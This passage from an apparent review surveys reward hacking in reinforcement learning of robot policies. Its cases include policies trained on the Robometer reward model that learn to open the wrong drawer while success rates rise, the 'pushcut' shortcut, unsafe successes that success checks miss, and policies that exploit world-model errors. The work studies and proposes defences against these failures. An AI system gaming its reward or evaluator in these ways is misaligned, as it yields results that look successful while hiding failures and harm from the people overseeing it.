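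The gain in success was also less impressive than it seems. Robometer training from the first policy raised success by 10 points over the eight runs, but in about half of the additional successes the robot also pulled the upper drawer open. Someone who wanted only one drawer open would have noticed this, but the official success rate did not take it into account. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 with the true reward.

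In a set of experiments that needed less compute, the team froze the policy and trained only a selector, which picked one of 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy to start from. This is a simpler version of the steering that Liang's team used with π0. Exploitation of the learned reward was severe. In one run trained on Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. A selector trained on true completion reached 54 successes from the same starting point. The policy learned no new movements in either case, so the reward alone determined which of its existing movements it repeated.

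Luo and colleagues ran 20 such selectors on two tasks, using either Robometer or LIV, an older reward model that measures how well the last image matches the instruction. Wrong-object failures rose clearly in 11 of the 20 runs, including all five drawer runs with Robometer but none of the six with LIV. The reweighting formula ranked these results well, with a correlation of 0.89 between the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures.

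The team also tried a small classifier trained on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. When used as the reward for the second starting policy, it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score brought no further benefit. A classifier trained on a few hundred good labels for one task thus worked better than a general reward model built from a million recordings. But some of the labelled attempts came from policies already trained against learned rewards, and a developer starting a new task wouldn't have such examples.

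### The drawer policies on a real arm

The error might have been rewarded only in simulated images, so Luo and colleagues built the cabinet at full scale and tested seven policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training: the first starting policy, three trained on Robometer, and three trained on true completion. In each of 120 rounds, the arm ran the starting policy, one Robometer-trained policy, and one completion-trained policy in random order.

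| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer nearly tripled the rate at which the real robot opened the wrong drawer, compared with training on true completion. The increase was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25. Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in at least 9 of its 40 trials, while no policy trained on true completion did so in more than 5. Robometer training also raised the success rate, but by too little to distinguish from chance with this many trials.

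The trial shows that the bad behavior carries over from simulation to a physical robot. It doesn't test training in the real world, where camera images are messier and a person might intervene, but Robometer's scores on the real videos suggest that the outcome would be similar. Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts.

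### Predicting which arrangement a policy will exploit

Luo and colleagues came up with their explanation for the main drawer results after seeing them. A second task tested that explanation. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. Its starting policy was trained on 48 demonstrations, half of which showed the decoy being stacked, so it chose a cube mostly by position, and colour had little effect.

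Under the growth rule, an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Here the policy chose between two positions, so a wrong stack mainly replaced a correct one. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, stacks made with the target cube scored 0.55 from the first position and 0.73 from the second, and stacks made with the decoy scored 0.52 and 0.67.

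This led to three predictions, each of which the team fixed before the training runs it concerned.

| Arrangement | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training on Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, decoy sometimes near-red and sometimes blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

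All three predictions came true. In the first arrangement, Robometer scored the wrong stack 0.67 and the correct one 0.55, and the policy learned to stack the wrong cube. Training on the true reward in the same arrangement eliminated wrong stacks. In the second arrangement, which differed only in that the two cubes were swapped, training on Robometer raised the success rate to 88 per cent. A developer who tested only that layout would have concluded that the reward model worked very well.

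The third arrangement is the hardest test of the explanation. Robometer gave stacks of the blue decoy very low scores, and the policy could not easily learn to choose a position separately for each decoy colour. The target's position was the better choice on average across both colours, so Luo and colleagues predicted that the policy would settle on it. Applying the formula separately to each colour would have predicted the opposite for the near-red decoy. They correctly judged what the policy could learn, but someone who judged this differently could have used the same formula and made the wrong prediction.

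The demonstrations also made this task unusually easy to exploit. People stacked the decoy in half of them, so the policy had no strong tendency to choose the named cube. A policy trained only on correct demonstrations would presumably start with far fewer wrong stacks for reinforcement learning to amplify.

### A check before training

The same reasoning gives developers a test that they can run before spending anything on training:

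1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation seeds.
2. Label every attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace.

The last step compares against all attempts for the drawer, because training can turn any kind of attempt into a wrong-drawer one, and against correct stacks for the cubes. Luo and colleagues used 5,040 attempts for one training run and needed between 120 and 512 for the check. Labels are automatic in a simulator, and a person could label that many videos of a real robot by hand.

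| Study | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of the attempts they compete with | Predicted increase | Extra wrong-object failures compared with true reward (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer, first policy | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes (after training) | 9.2 |
| Drawer, Robometer, second policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes (after training) | 5.3 |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 9.7 |
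| Drawer, Robometer recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 9.2 |
| Cubes, target first | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 68.8 |
| Cubes, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 0 |
| Cubes, target first, two decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 0 |

The check predicted the outcome correctly in all seven of these studies and in two more that tested a repair. The team made seven of the nine predictions before training. That is a good record, but the nine studies cover only two tasks and several share a starting policy, so they amount to fewer than nine independent tests.

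The check predicts only the direction of the change. Wrong-drawer attempts outscored the average by 0.07 with the Robometer recipe and by 0.29 with plain Robometer, yet both rewards raised wrong-drawer failures by 9.2 points. The check is still a better guide than the usual measure, which is the reward model's ability to rank successes above wrong-object failures. Across the drawer selectors trained on Robometer, the gap between the wrong-object score and the average score had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured rise in wrong-object failures, compared with 0.10 for the usual measure.

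A more serious limitation is that the check only covers failures that someone has identified in advance. Luo and colleagues looked for wrong-object failures because they knew about them. If a policy occasionally opened the right drawer by yanking the whole cabinet forward, the check would miss this unless someone had labeled those attempts separately. The check also can't assess a failure that the starting policy never produces.

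### Putting the other objects back

When the check rejects a reward, the developer has to change it. Luo and colleagues observed that a wrong-drawer attempt earns its score by moving something the instruction doesn't mention, so they remove that movement from the images before Robometer scores them. Their program saves the simulator's full state at each of the eight frames to be scored. After the attempt, it restores each state, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the image again. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the edited frames show both drawers shut, and the score is low.

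On the first drawer policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. The check therefore predicted that training would not increase wrong-object failures. Over three runs, they rose by only 1.9 points while success rose by 14.1, almost exactly as with training on true completion. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had performed so badly, three runs ended with no wrong stacks, and the success rate rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real arm, the repaired drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

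Two controls support the explanation. When the team rendered the frames again without putting anything back, the policies exploited the reward as before. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. It failed because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer at least that far and so earned nothing. Under this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

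The repair needs a simulator because the program has to read every object's position, move some objects after the fact and render a scene that never occurred. A real robot's camera records only what happened. Image-editing software might one day produce similar frames, but its mistakes would then become part of the reward. For now, developers can use the method on policies they train in simulation and then transfer to a real robot, as Luo's team did.

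A simulator that can put a drawer back also tracks how far each drawer is open, so for a task like this one, a developer could use that measurement to reward moving the right drawer. The repair is more useful when there are hundreds of tasks and developers don't want to write a success rule for each, since it requires only a list of the objects named in each instruction.

However, putting objects back hides everything the robot did to them, so a robot that knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer would receive a reward for a scene in which the glass was still standing. The repair also doesn't address failures that involve the right object, such as a drawer that looks open enough but isn't.

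### From small policies to VLAs

The main CriticHack experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the real-robot trials cover only the drawer. The policies are also much simpler than a VLA. Each learned a single task from demonstrations and took camera images and the state of the arm as input. Only the reward model received the instruction, so the policy had no language ability that might have led it to the middle drawer. Luo and colleagues chose small policies so that they could repeat every run, and that repetition makes their results convincing. But the size of the effect could be quite different in a policy that already follows instructions well.

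Other teams that trained VLAs on learned rewards in 2026 were aware of the problem. *VLAW* (2026) used a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL model to label a VLA's attempts, and found that the model marked too many failures as successes when asked for a plain yes or no. The team instead counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false successes on 40 human-labelled attempts. A stricter threshold helps when the model gives "yes" a lower probability for failures than for successes. It would help little on the drawer task, because RoboReward gave wrong-drawer attempts the same average score as successes, and Robometer gave them nearly the same.

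Another approach is to keep retraining the reward model as the policy changes, which Christiano's team had found necessary in Pong. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) alternated between updating a reward model on the robot's latest attempts and training the policy on its scores. On real-world tasks, this raised success rates by 20 to 26 per cent over the starting policy, and by 8 to 12 per cent over a version that kept the reward model fixed but used the same amount of data and training. The result suggests that a fixed reward model becomes less useful as the policy moves away from the attempts it was built for. As with the drawer, though, a failure can become more common even while the success rate rises.

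*ProcVLM* (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA, on two tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, using a mostly learned reward even though the simulator reported true success. At each step the policy earned the increase in predicted progress, with any single change limited to 0.2. Success in the simulator added only 0.1, because the team wanted the learned signal to dominate. An attempt whose predicted progress rose smoothly from 0 to 1 would earn 1.0 from the learned reward, plus 0.1 if it succeeded. A failed attempt with the same predicted progress would therefore earn about 91 per cent as much as a successful one.

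The team compared Robometer with other reward models in this way. The set-up already has a policy that reads instructions, a learned reward and a simulator that records where the objects end up, which is most of what a CriticHack experiment on a VLA would need. It lacks a separate count of wrong-object failures before and after training.

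## What rule-based success checks leave out

A simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can determine without a reward model whether a task succeeded. Many VLA studies therefore train in simulation on a short rule such as "the can is next to the pot". Wan and colleagues call this a goal predicate, a true-or-false test of the final state. The test avoids the visual errors that led Robometer to give the wrong drawer a high score, but it covers only the conditions its author wrote down, which seldom include how the robot reached that state.

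### Training on the final state alone

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, trained OpenVLA-OFT on rules of this kind. An attempt earns 1 if the simulator reports success and 0 otherwise. There is no value function. Instead, the policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the program compares each attempt's reward R with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

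If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the program discards the group and samples another.

Every action in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the robot knocks over a glass and then puts the can in the right place, training reinforces the knock along with the placement. If knocks are equally common in successful and failed attempts, their effects on training cancel out on average, but the reward includes no penalty for them.

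Li and colleagues also encourage the policy to explore. They make its choice of actions more random during practice and let unlikely actions gain probability faster. They also remove the KL penalty, partly to save memory and partly because it might hold back new behaviour. They still cap the size of each update, but nothing limits how far the policy can move from its demonstrations over many updates.

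| Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated tabletop tasks) | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, starting from one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| RoboTwin 1.0 (simulated two-armed tasks) | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Four tasks on real robots, after training in simulation | 17.5% | 38.5% |

The simulated evaluations use the same kind of check as the reward, so they can't reveal anything the check omits. The real-robot result is better evidence that the policy learned something useful. The method also needs a reasonably competent starting policy. It failed completely when the initial success rate was zero and gained almost nothing when it was below 5 per cent.

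### Pushing where people lifted

In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, the robot has to move a can to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and set it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push in tasks where it had to place one object to the left or right of another.

Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for a push-driven shortcut. They present it as a discovery and compare it to the "aha moment" in the training of the language model DeepSeek-R1. In their view, the simple reward made it possible, because the reward is the same whether the robot pushes the can into place or grasps it and moves it there.

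The reweighting formula keeps equally rewarded outcomes in the same proportion, so equal rewards alone wouldn't make pushing take over. A method spreads when it passes the check more often than the alternatives, so pushing was probably more reliable for this policy than grasping, which can miss or drop the can. Unlike RECAP's reward, this one has no penalty per step, so speed would matter only if attempts were running out of time. Success on the can task rose from 28 to 61 per cent, but Li and colleagues don't say in their discussion of pushcut how many of those successes were pushes.

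Whether this is specification gaming depends on what the person who set the task wanted. If a sealed can slides across an empty table and stops by the pot, that person has the result they asked for, by a method that nobody demonstrated. If the can is open and soup spills over the rim, the rule still returns "true" and the reward is still 1, but a cook would not accept the result. That would be gaming under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, even though the arm might make the same movement in both cases. A benchmark designer who included the task to measure grasping could also object to sliding the sealed can.

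A departure from the demonstrations therefore isn't enough to show gaming. People lift cans partly to avoid spills and scrapes and partly out of habit, and a recording of the lift doesn't distinguish between these reasons. To show gaming, someone has to name a requirement that the task's author would endorse and show that the new method breaks it. To blame reinforcement learning, they also have to show that such breaches became more common during training. Li and colleagues report no damage or spills from pushing, so pushcut looks like a harmless new method on the published evidence. But it appeared in a simulated scene where little could go wrong, and the same reward would also have encouraged it in a riskier scene.

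A developer who wants the robot to lift can reward the method as well as the result. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) does something close to this in a pick-and-place task, giving 0.2 when the robot grasps the object and 1 when it places it. This makes pushing less attractive, but the robot may still learn to push. Suppose it grasps the object in 90 per cent of attempts and places it in 60 per cent, for an average reward of 0.78. If the final check accepts pushed objects and pushing succeeds 80 per cent of the time, pushing has a higher average reward of 0.80. A bonus for grasping also brings back the intermediate rewards that went wrong for Popov's arm, and it discourages pushing even where pushing would be fine.

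### Successes that break other rules

Several teams have measured how often a successful attempt breaks a requirement outside the success check. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, recorded 24 VLAs on LIBERO and on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and scored each recording against a separate list of eight kinds of limit. For example, contact forces must stay below 200 newtons, objects that aren't part of the task must move no more than 5 mm, and a carried object must tilt no more than 15 degrees. Fan and colleagues drop a limit where the task requires breaking it, as when a robot has to tip a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

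*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examined a similar question in navigation, where an agent follows a described route to a target. Simulators usually let the agent slide along an obstacle after hitting it. When the researchers made obstacles block the agent instead, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. Much of the measured success had therefore depended on the agent being able to keep moving after a collision.

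| Study and setting | Share of successes that broke a limit |
|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, LIBERO, 18 policies | 20% on average |
| Fan and colleagues, RoboCasa-365, nine policies | 38–56% |
| Fan and colleagues, small trial on a real arm | 4 of 26 |
| *Successful but Unsafe*, six navigation agents, sliding allowed | 38.5–56.8% had contact |

These shares depend heavily on the limits the researchers set. When Fan and colleagues halved the force limit, the share of successes that broke a limit rose to 37 per cent on LIBERO and 71 per cent in the kitchen. When they relaxed the limits on force, displacement, tilt and joint torque together, allowing 500 newtons of force and 50 mm of displacement, the share fell to 2 per cent on LIBERO and 19 per cent in the kitchen. Many of the force violations are also brief. On LIBERO they typically last a single control step, a twentieth of a second, and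 the simulator may estimate such brief forces inaccurately.

Some limits may be wrong for the task. When the policies moved an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt, by every policy, broke at least one limit. Either the task can't be done within the limits or all the policies share a flaw, and Fan and colleagues' data can't show which.

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the policies are at fault more generally. Its rules cover the order of events. For instance, a grasp must stay stable until the robot releases the object, and a gripper that has touched raw food must not pick up ready-to-eat food before it has been near a sanitising step. On RoboCasa365, policies broke 6.6 per cent of the rules that applied to them, while human operators broke 0.73 per cent in their demonstrations. A person reviewed all 81 violations the program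 found in the human recordings from both simulators and agreed with every one. The demonstrations were all successful, so the comparison somewhat favours the humans, but it suggests that most of the policies' violations are avoidable.

### Are more successful policies safer?

On LIBERO, more successful policies tend to break rules less often. Huang and colleagues counted violations per opportunity, so that a policy that barely moves doesn't look safe merely because it attempts little. Across seven policies, the correlation between this rate and success was −0.99. On RoboCasa365 it was +0.66, so more successful policies tended to break rules more often, but with only five policies that could easily be chance.

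Fan and colleagues' kitchen results show more clearly how a higher success rate can hide unsafe behaviour. Among five policies tested on the same starting scenes, success ranged from 43 to 82 per cent, but the share of all attempts that stayed within the limits hardly varied, at 49 to 52 per cent. Between 45 and 48 per cent of each policy's successes were unsafe. The most successful policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, therefore succeeded unsafely in 38 per cent of its attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the least successful. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first of the nine kitchen policies on success and sixth on safety.

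Across both simulators, 58 per cent of failed attempts broke a limit, compared with 22 per cent of successful ones. Suppose reinforcement learning raised a policy's success rate from 50 to 90 per cent and left both of those shares unchanged. Unsafe attempts would fall from 40 to about 26 per cent of the total because there would be fewer failures, but unsafe successes would rise from 11 to about 20 per cent. The success check can't detect this increase, which would be larger if training favoured unsafe methods because they passed the check more reliably.

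### The missing before-and-after test

Very little direct evidence shows how reinforcement learning affects these rates. Sixteen of the 18 policies that Fan and colleagues tested on LIBERO had learned from demonstrations alone. Their unsafe successes show what a success check misses, but they aren't examples of gaming, because the check wasn't part of their training.

The other two were trained with reinforcement learning. π-RL-130 stayed within the limits in 76.4 per cent of attempts and RIPT-VLA in 78.2 per cent. Neither result is unusual, since the 13 imitation-trained policies with success rates above 90 per cent averaged about 79 per cent, ranging from 72 to 82. Fan and colleagues didn't test either model before its reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether that training made the models more or less safe.

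Huang and colleagues compared one model, GR00T N1.5, under three kinds of training, but all three used demonstrations. Success rose from 17.8 to 54.7 per cent, while the overall violation rate stayed at about five per 100 opportunities. Unstable grasps fell from 4.4 to 2.5 per 100 opportunities, but failures to get an object or liquid into its container rose from 3.8 to 8.2. A before-and-after study of reinforcement learning would need the same breakdown, since the overall rate could stay flat while one kind of violation doubled.

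The closest thing to such a study is a set of control runs by Luo and colleagues, in which training on true completion left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one side effect in one task. Learning more would take little work, because *SimpleVLA-RL* and the safety benchmarks both use LIBERO. Someone could score recordings from before and after training against Fan and colleagues' limits without running any new training.

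### Putting safety into the success rule

One obvious fix is to count an unsafe attempt as a failure. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 75 tasks in five groups: grasping objects by a safe part, working with a person, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding a hand that holds an object, and refusing dangerous instructions. In the four groups that involve movement, any violation ends the attempt immediately and counts as a failure.

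Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 35 to 89 per cent of attempts, depending on the group and difficulty level. In the hardest hand-avoidance tasks it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time and collided 10.0 per cent of the time, so most of its failures involved no collision. It often hesitated until time ran out, got the arm into an awkward position, or carefully picked up the wrong object. A combined success rate would not distinguish these failures from collisions, so Cui and colleagues report collisions separately.

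A combined rule can be too strict to learn from when it is used as a training reward. Luo and colleagues found this when they withheld the reward from drawer attempts that had nudged anything else. An all-or-nothing rule also scores a light touch as badly as a violent impact.

### Giving each cost its own budget

A more flexible approach keeps the task reward and measures each kind of harm separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, do this with a constrained objective. (Despite the name, SafeVLA-Bench comes from a different team.) In the form given by the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), training seeks the policy with the highest task return that satisfies a set of limits:

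maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ cⱼ,ₜ ] ≤ dⱼ for every cost j

Here r is the task reward, cⱼ is a cost such as hitting an obstacle, dⱼ is the limit on that cost, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose there is no discounting and a robot can work either carefully, succeeding 60 per cent of the time with 0.1 collisions per attempt, or quickly, succeeding 80 per cent of the time with 0.5 collisions per attempt. A reward for success alone favours the quick method. If collisions are limited to an average of 0.2 per attempt, the best policy uses the quick method in a quarter of attempts and succeeds 65 per cent of the time.

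The usual way to find such a policy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision and adjust the penalty's weight during training. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the collision limit and falls while it is below the limit. In this example, the weight would settle at 0.5, where the two methods score equally after the penalty. The developer has to decide how many collisions are acceptable instead of guessing the weight in advance.

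Zhang and colleagues add other safeguards to this objective. They specify the safety requirements, deliberately provoke unsafe behaviour during training, and then test the trained policy under unfamiliar conditions. On simulated tasks in which a mobile robot finds and handles objects, *SafeVLA* reports that its measure of safety violations fell by 84 per cent, while task success rose by 3.85 per cent. A large cut in measured harm therefore need not reduce success, at least when the policy starts with many avoidable violations.

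However, the budget applies to the average over many attempts, so the policy in the example stays within it despite colliding half the time when it works quickly. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that relying on soft penalties in this way can leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious. It instead trains a network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training maximises the task reward while the robot can do so, and favours recovery when the robot is close to losing that ability. Across five benchmarks, this method reduced safety costs by an average of 57 per cent compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

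Other teams leave the policy unchanged and correct its actions as it runs. *VLSA* (2025) changes each action only as much as needed to keep the arm clear of known obstacles. In cluttered LIBERO scenes, with the robot limited to movements without rotation, this raised the share of collision-free attempts from 18.7 per cent for π0.5 to 77.9 per cent. *CarryOn* (2026) reports that a similar filter let a real robot move a carrot past an obstacle without contact in 20 of 20 attempts, compared with none for the unfiltered policy. A filter can protect against bad behaviour that a policy learned from its reward, but only for hazards that the filter can detect.

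Asking the robot to be careful works much less well. When Huang and colleagues added a long list of safety instructions to the prompt of a GR00T model, the share of attempts with a violation fell from 71.8 to 65.1 per cent, but the success rate fell from 43.9 to 6.9 per cent.

### Someone has to write the list

Constrained training limits only the costs that its designers included. If they included collisions but not spills, a policy can spill any amount without exceeding a limit, and training will favor spilling if it makes success more likely. Separate costs make the specification longer and easier to inspect, but it can still be incomplete.

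The benchmarks can differ widely in what they check. Fan and colleagues monitor the torque on the robot's joints but not contamination from raw food, while Huang and colleagues do the reverse. Fan and colleagues also say their rules don't cover heat damage, actual spills or closeness to people, because these would need other measurements. *SafeStage* (2026) also covers hazards before and after the task, which a check at the moment of success would miss.

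A model could help write or score the list. ShieldVLA already replaces hand-made cost labels with safety scores from a vision-language model that follows a rubric. This saves labour and could cover hazards that are hard to express as a formula. But it also reintroduces the weaknesses of learned judges, now in the part of the system meant to restrain the policy. If the model tends to overlook a kind of damage, training will not teach the policy to avoid it.

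Rules written for one way of doing a task may also not apply when a robot learns another. Fan and colleagues' limit on tilting applies to an object the robot is holding, and Huang and colleagues' rule about stable grasps applies only once a grasp begins. A robot that learned to push an open can across the table would trigger neither rule, even if the can tipped over. Its record on both could improve simply because it had stopped lifting things. However, Huang and colleagues' method also counts how often each rule applies, so a developer who saw a sudden drop in grasps would have reason to watch the recordings.

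## Training and choosing actions with an imperfect simulator

Even a complete success rule depends on the simulator that supplies the outcome. This is not a problem in a benchmark such as LIBERO, where the policy is evaluated in simulation. But if the policy will run on a physical robot, the simulator only predicts what would happen, so training can reward an action that succeeds in simulation and fails in reality.

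### Why developers predict outcomes

Practice on a real robot is slow because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt and stop the arm before it breaks something. Group-comparison methods like the one in *SimpleVLA-RL* also need fresh attempts each time the policy changes. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced the robot with a learned simulator that generates 24 frames of video in about six seconds. They trained a policy on one task in 25 to 35 hours. Predicting outcomes also lets a robot compare several actions before it commits to one.

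Policies trained in a hand-built physics simulator can perform poorly on real robots. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a π0.5 policy trained only in simulation succeeded in 6.3 per cent of real pick-and-place attempts. The full method, which also trains on real demonstrations, reached 81.3 per cent.

Many teams now use a world model instead, usually a video generator. It doesn't need hand-made objects, but it's unreliable in situations that its training recordings rarely cover. *VLAW* and *WorldGuide* (2026) both describe a bias towards predicting success, which comes from training mostly on successful demonstrations. If the recordings rarely show a gripper closing beside a cup and missing it, the model has little basis for predicting that failure.

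Suppose a policy grips a cup squarely in 30 per cent of attempts, catches only the rim in 20 per cent and misses in the rest. In reality the cup always slips from a rim grip, but the world model predicts a successful lift. Predicted success is 50 per cent and real success is 30 per cent. Both grips earn the same reward, so training keeps them at a three-to-two ratio. Once training eliminates the misses, predicted success is 100 per cent and real success is 60 per cent. If the world model also wrongly predicts that some square grips will slip, the rim grip scores higher, and strong enough optimisation drives real success towards zero.

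A policy can also fail in reality without having exploited the simulator's errors, for example because real camera images look unlike the simulated ones. That may be all that happened to Shi's simulation-only policy. Low real-world success after training in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a policy exploited the simulator. Stronger evidence would be that training made the policy more likely to choose actions whose outcomes the simulator predicts wrongly.

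### VLA-RFT: a reward for resembling the expert

Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, trained a small world model of 138 million parameters on LIBERO recordings. It receives the frames so far and the robot's actions, and learns to give a high probability to the frame that came next. The team separately trained a VLA on demonstrations. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the policy proposes several chunks of actions from the same recorded frame, and the world model generates a short video of each. The reward for a chunk is

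R = −Σ [ λ₁ · L1(ôₜ, oₜ) + λ₂ · LPIPS(ôₜ, oₜ) ]

where ô is a predicted frame and o is the matching frame of a reference video. L1 is the difference between their pixels, LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. A perfect match earns zero and anything else earns less. The policy then learns from comparisons within the group, as in *SimpleVLA-RL*.

In the version that worked best, the world model also generates the reference video from the expert's recorded actions. If the model blurs the cup, it does so in both videos, so much of the error cancels out.

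After 400 training steps, average success on LIBERO rose from 86.6 to 91.1 per cent. Rewarding closeness to the expert's actions without using a world model added only 1.1 points. With objects moved by up to 5 cm, training raised success from 48.0 to 52.5 per cent. These success rates come from LIBERO's own simulator, so errors in the world model could not inflate them.

Li and colleagues call this a "verified reward", but it doesn't check whether the task succeeded. It measures resemblance to a demonstration over one short chunk, which leaves little room for gaming. To exploit it, a policy would need actions whose predicted video matches the expert's but whose real result differs, such as a grip slightly off centre that the model shows as centred. The reward also gives low scores to methods better than the expert's. The robot that learned to wiggle a connector into its port would have lost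 reward for doing so. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their policy still depends on the quality of its demonstrations, and suggest learned reward models such as VLAC as an alternative. Those could reward new methods, but they would bring back the errors of learned judges.

### When predicted success runs ahead of real success

Other teams reward the policy when the world model predicts success, which gives the policy more freedom and more ways to exploit the model. Liu and colleagues describe what they call reward hacking in a task where a real arm had to push a cube into a dustpan. Before reinforcement learning, the policy pushed at imprecise angles. After training in the world model, it moved in front of the cube, a path that the model couldn't simulate accurately.

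To address this, they ran the trained policy on the robot, added the recordings to the world model's training data, and retrained the policy from its starting point. They did the same for a task in which the robot placed a cup on a plate.

| Real success in 30 attempts | Cube | Cup |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| After training in the first world model | 40.0% | 36.7% |
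| After training in the updated world model | 53.3% | 50.0% |

Success on the cube task rose even in the round that produced the reward hacking, so a developer watching only the success rate would have seen steady progress. The evidence for the hacking is a description of example videos, and there is no count of how often it happened. The hacking occurred on the task where the world model was weaker. In 50 test recordings per task, the model's reward matched the real outcome 78 per cent of the time for the cube and 94 per cent for the cup.

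When Liu and colleagues left near misses out of the training data, the share of generated videos that showed the right outcome fell from 90 to 54 per cent in their real-world test.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, argue that the main obstacle to this kind of training is unreliable prediction, including false signals of success. They call a systematic mismatch between predicted and real outcomes "hallucination". They say it grows because the model builds each stretch of video on frames it generated itself, so small errors accumulate, and because training moves the policy away from the behaviour the model learned from.

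In their LIBERO experiments, the policy's success inside the world model could keep rising while its success in the benchmark's simulator lagged behind. The gap narrowed after the team retrained the world model on the updated policy's attempts. Exploitation would produce this pattern, although the curves don't show which false successes became more common.

A comparison on two groups of LIBERO tasks shows how much the fresh recordings helped:

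| Recordings used to train the world model | Policy's success |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy, 1,000 from the updated policy | 82.5% |

The extra thousand recordings added 1.7 points when they came from the old policy and 6.7 when they came from the new one. A world model evidently needs updating as the policy changes, as Christiano's reward models did. Jiang and colleagues also start some simulated attempts just before the point where the policy tends to fail, so that fewer errors build up by then. Without this, the success rate was 79.7 per cent.

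World models can still improve policies despite these errors. On three real tasks with a Franka arm, Jiang and colleagues raised average success from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent, while an earlier method that treated its world model's predictions as accurate reached 64.5. A large amount of flawed practice can also help more than a small amount of accurate practice. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), policies that practised only in a world model, with an untuned vision-language model as judge, reached 52.3 per cent, compared with 47.9 for policies that received true rewards for about 500 attempts in the benchmark's simulator.

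Another approach is to give unreliable simulated attempts less influence on the policy. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate how unreliable each attempt is. This improved results on LIBERO, but the estimator learns from hand-designed warning signs, such as inconsistent depth, and may miss other kinds of error. *WoVR+* (2026) argues that existing methods either don't address reliability explicitly or treat one part of the problem in isolation.

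### How well a judge reads generated video

A world model that produces only video also needs a judge to score that video, and the judge may be less accurate on generated video than on real recordings. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) measured this for a world model of a two-armed robot by testing its judge on real recordings of a π0.5 policy, 20 per task, and on videos that the world model generated. The judge follows Robometer's design but predicts only success, because operators' detours and retries had made progress labels unreliable.

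| Task | Judge's accuracy on real video | Judge's accuracy on generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Pull out a plug | 95% | 80% |
| Pour water | 100% | 90% |
| Clean a mirror | 90% | 82% |
| Grasp and release on command | 80% | 72% |
| Pass on a flame | 95% | 96% |
| Fold towels | 60% | 65% |
| Reported average | 87% | 79% |

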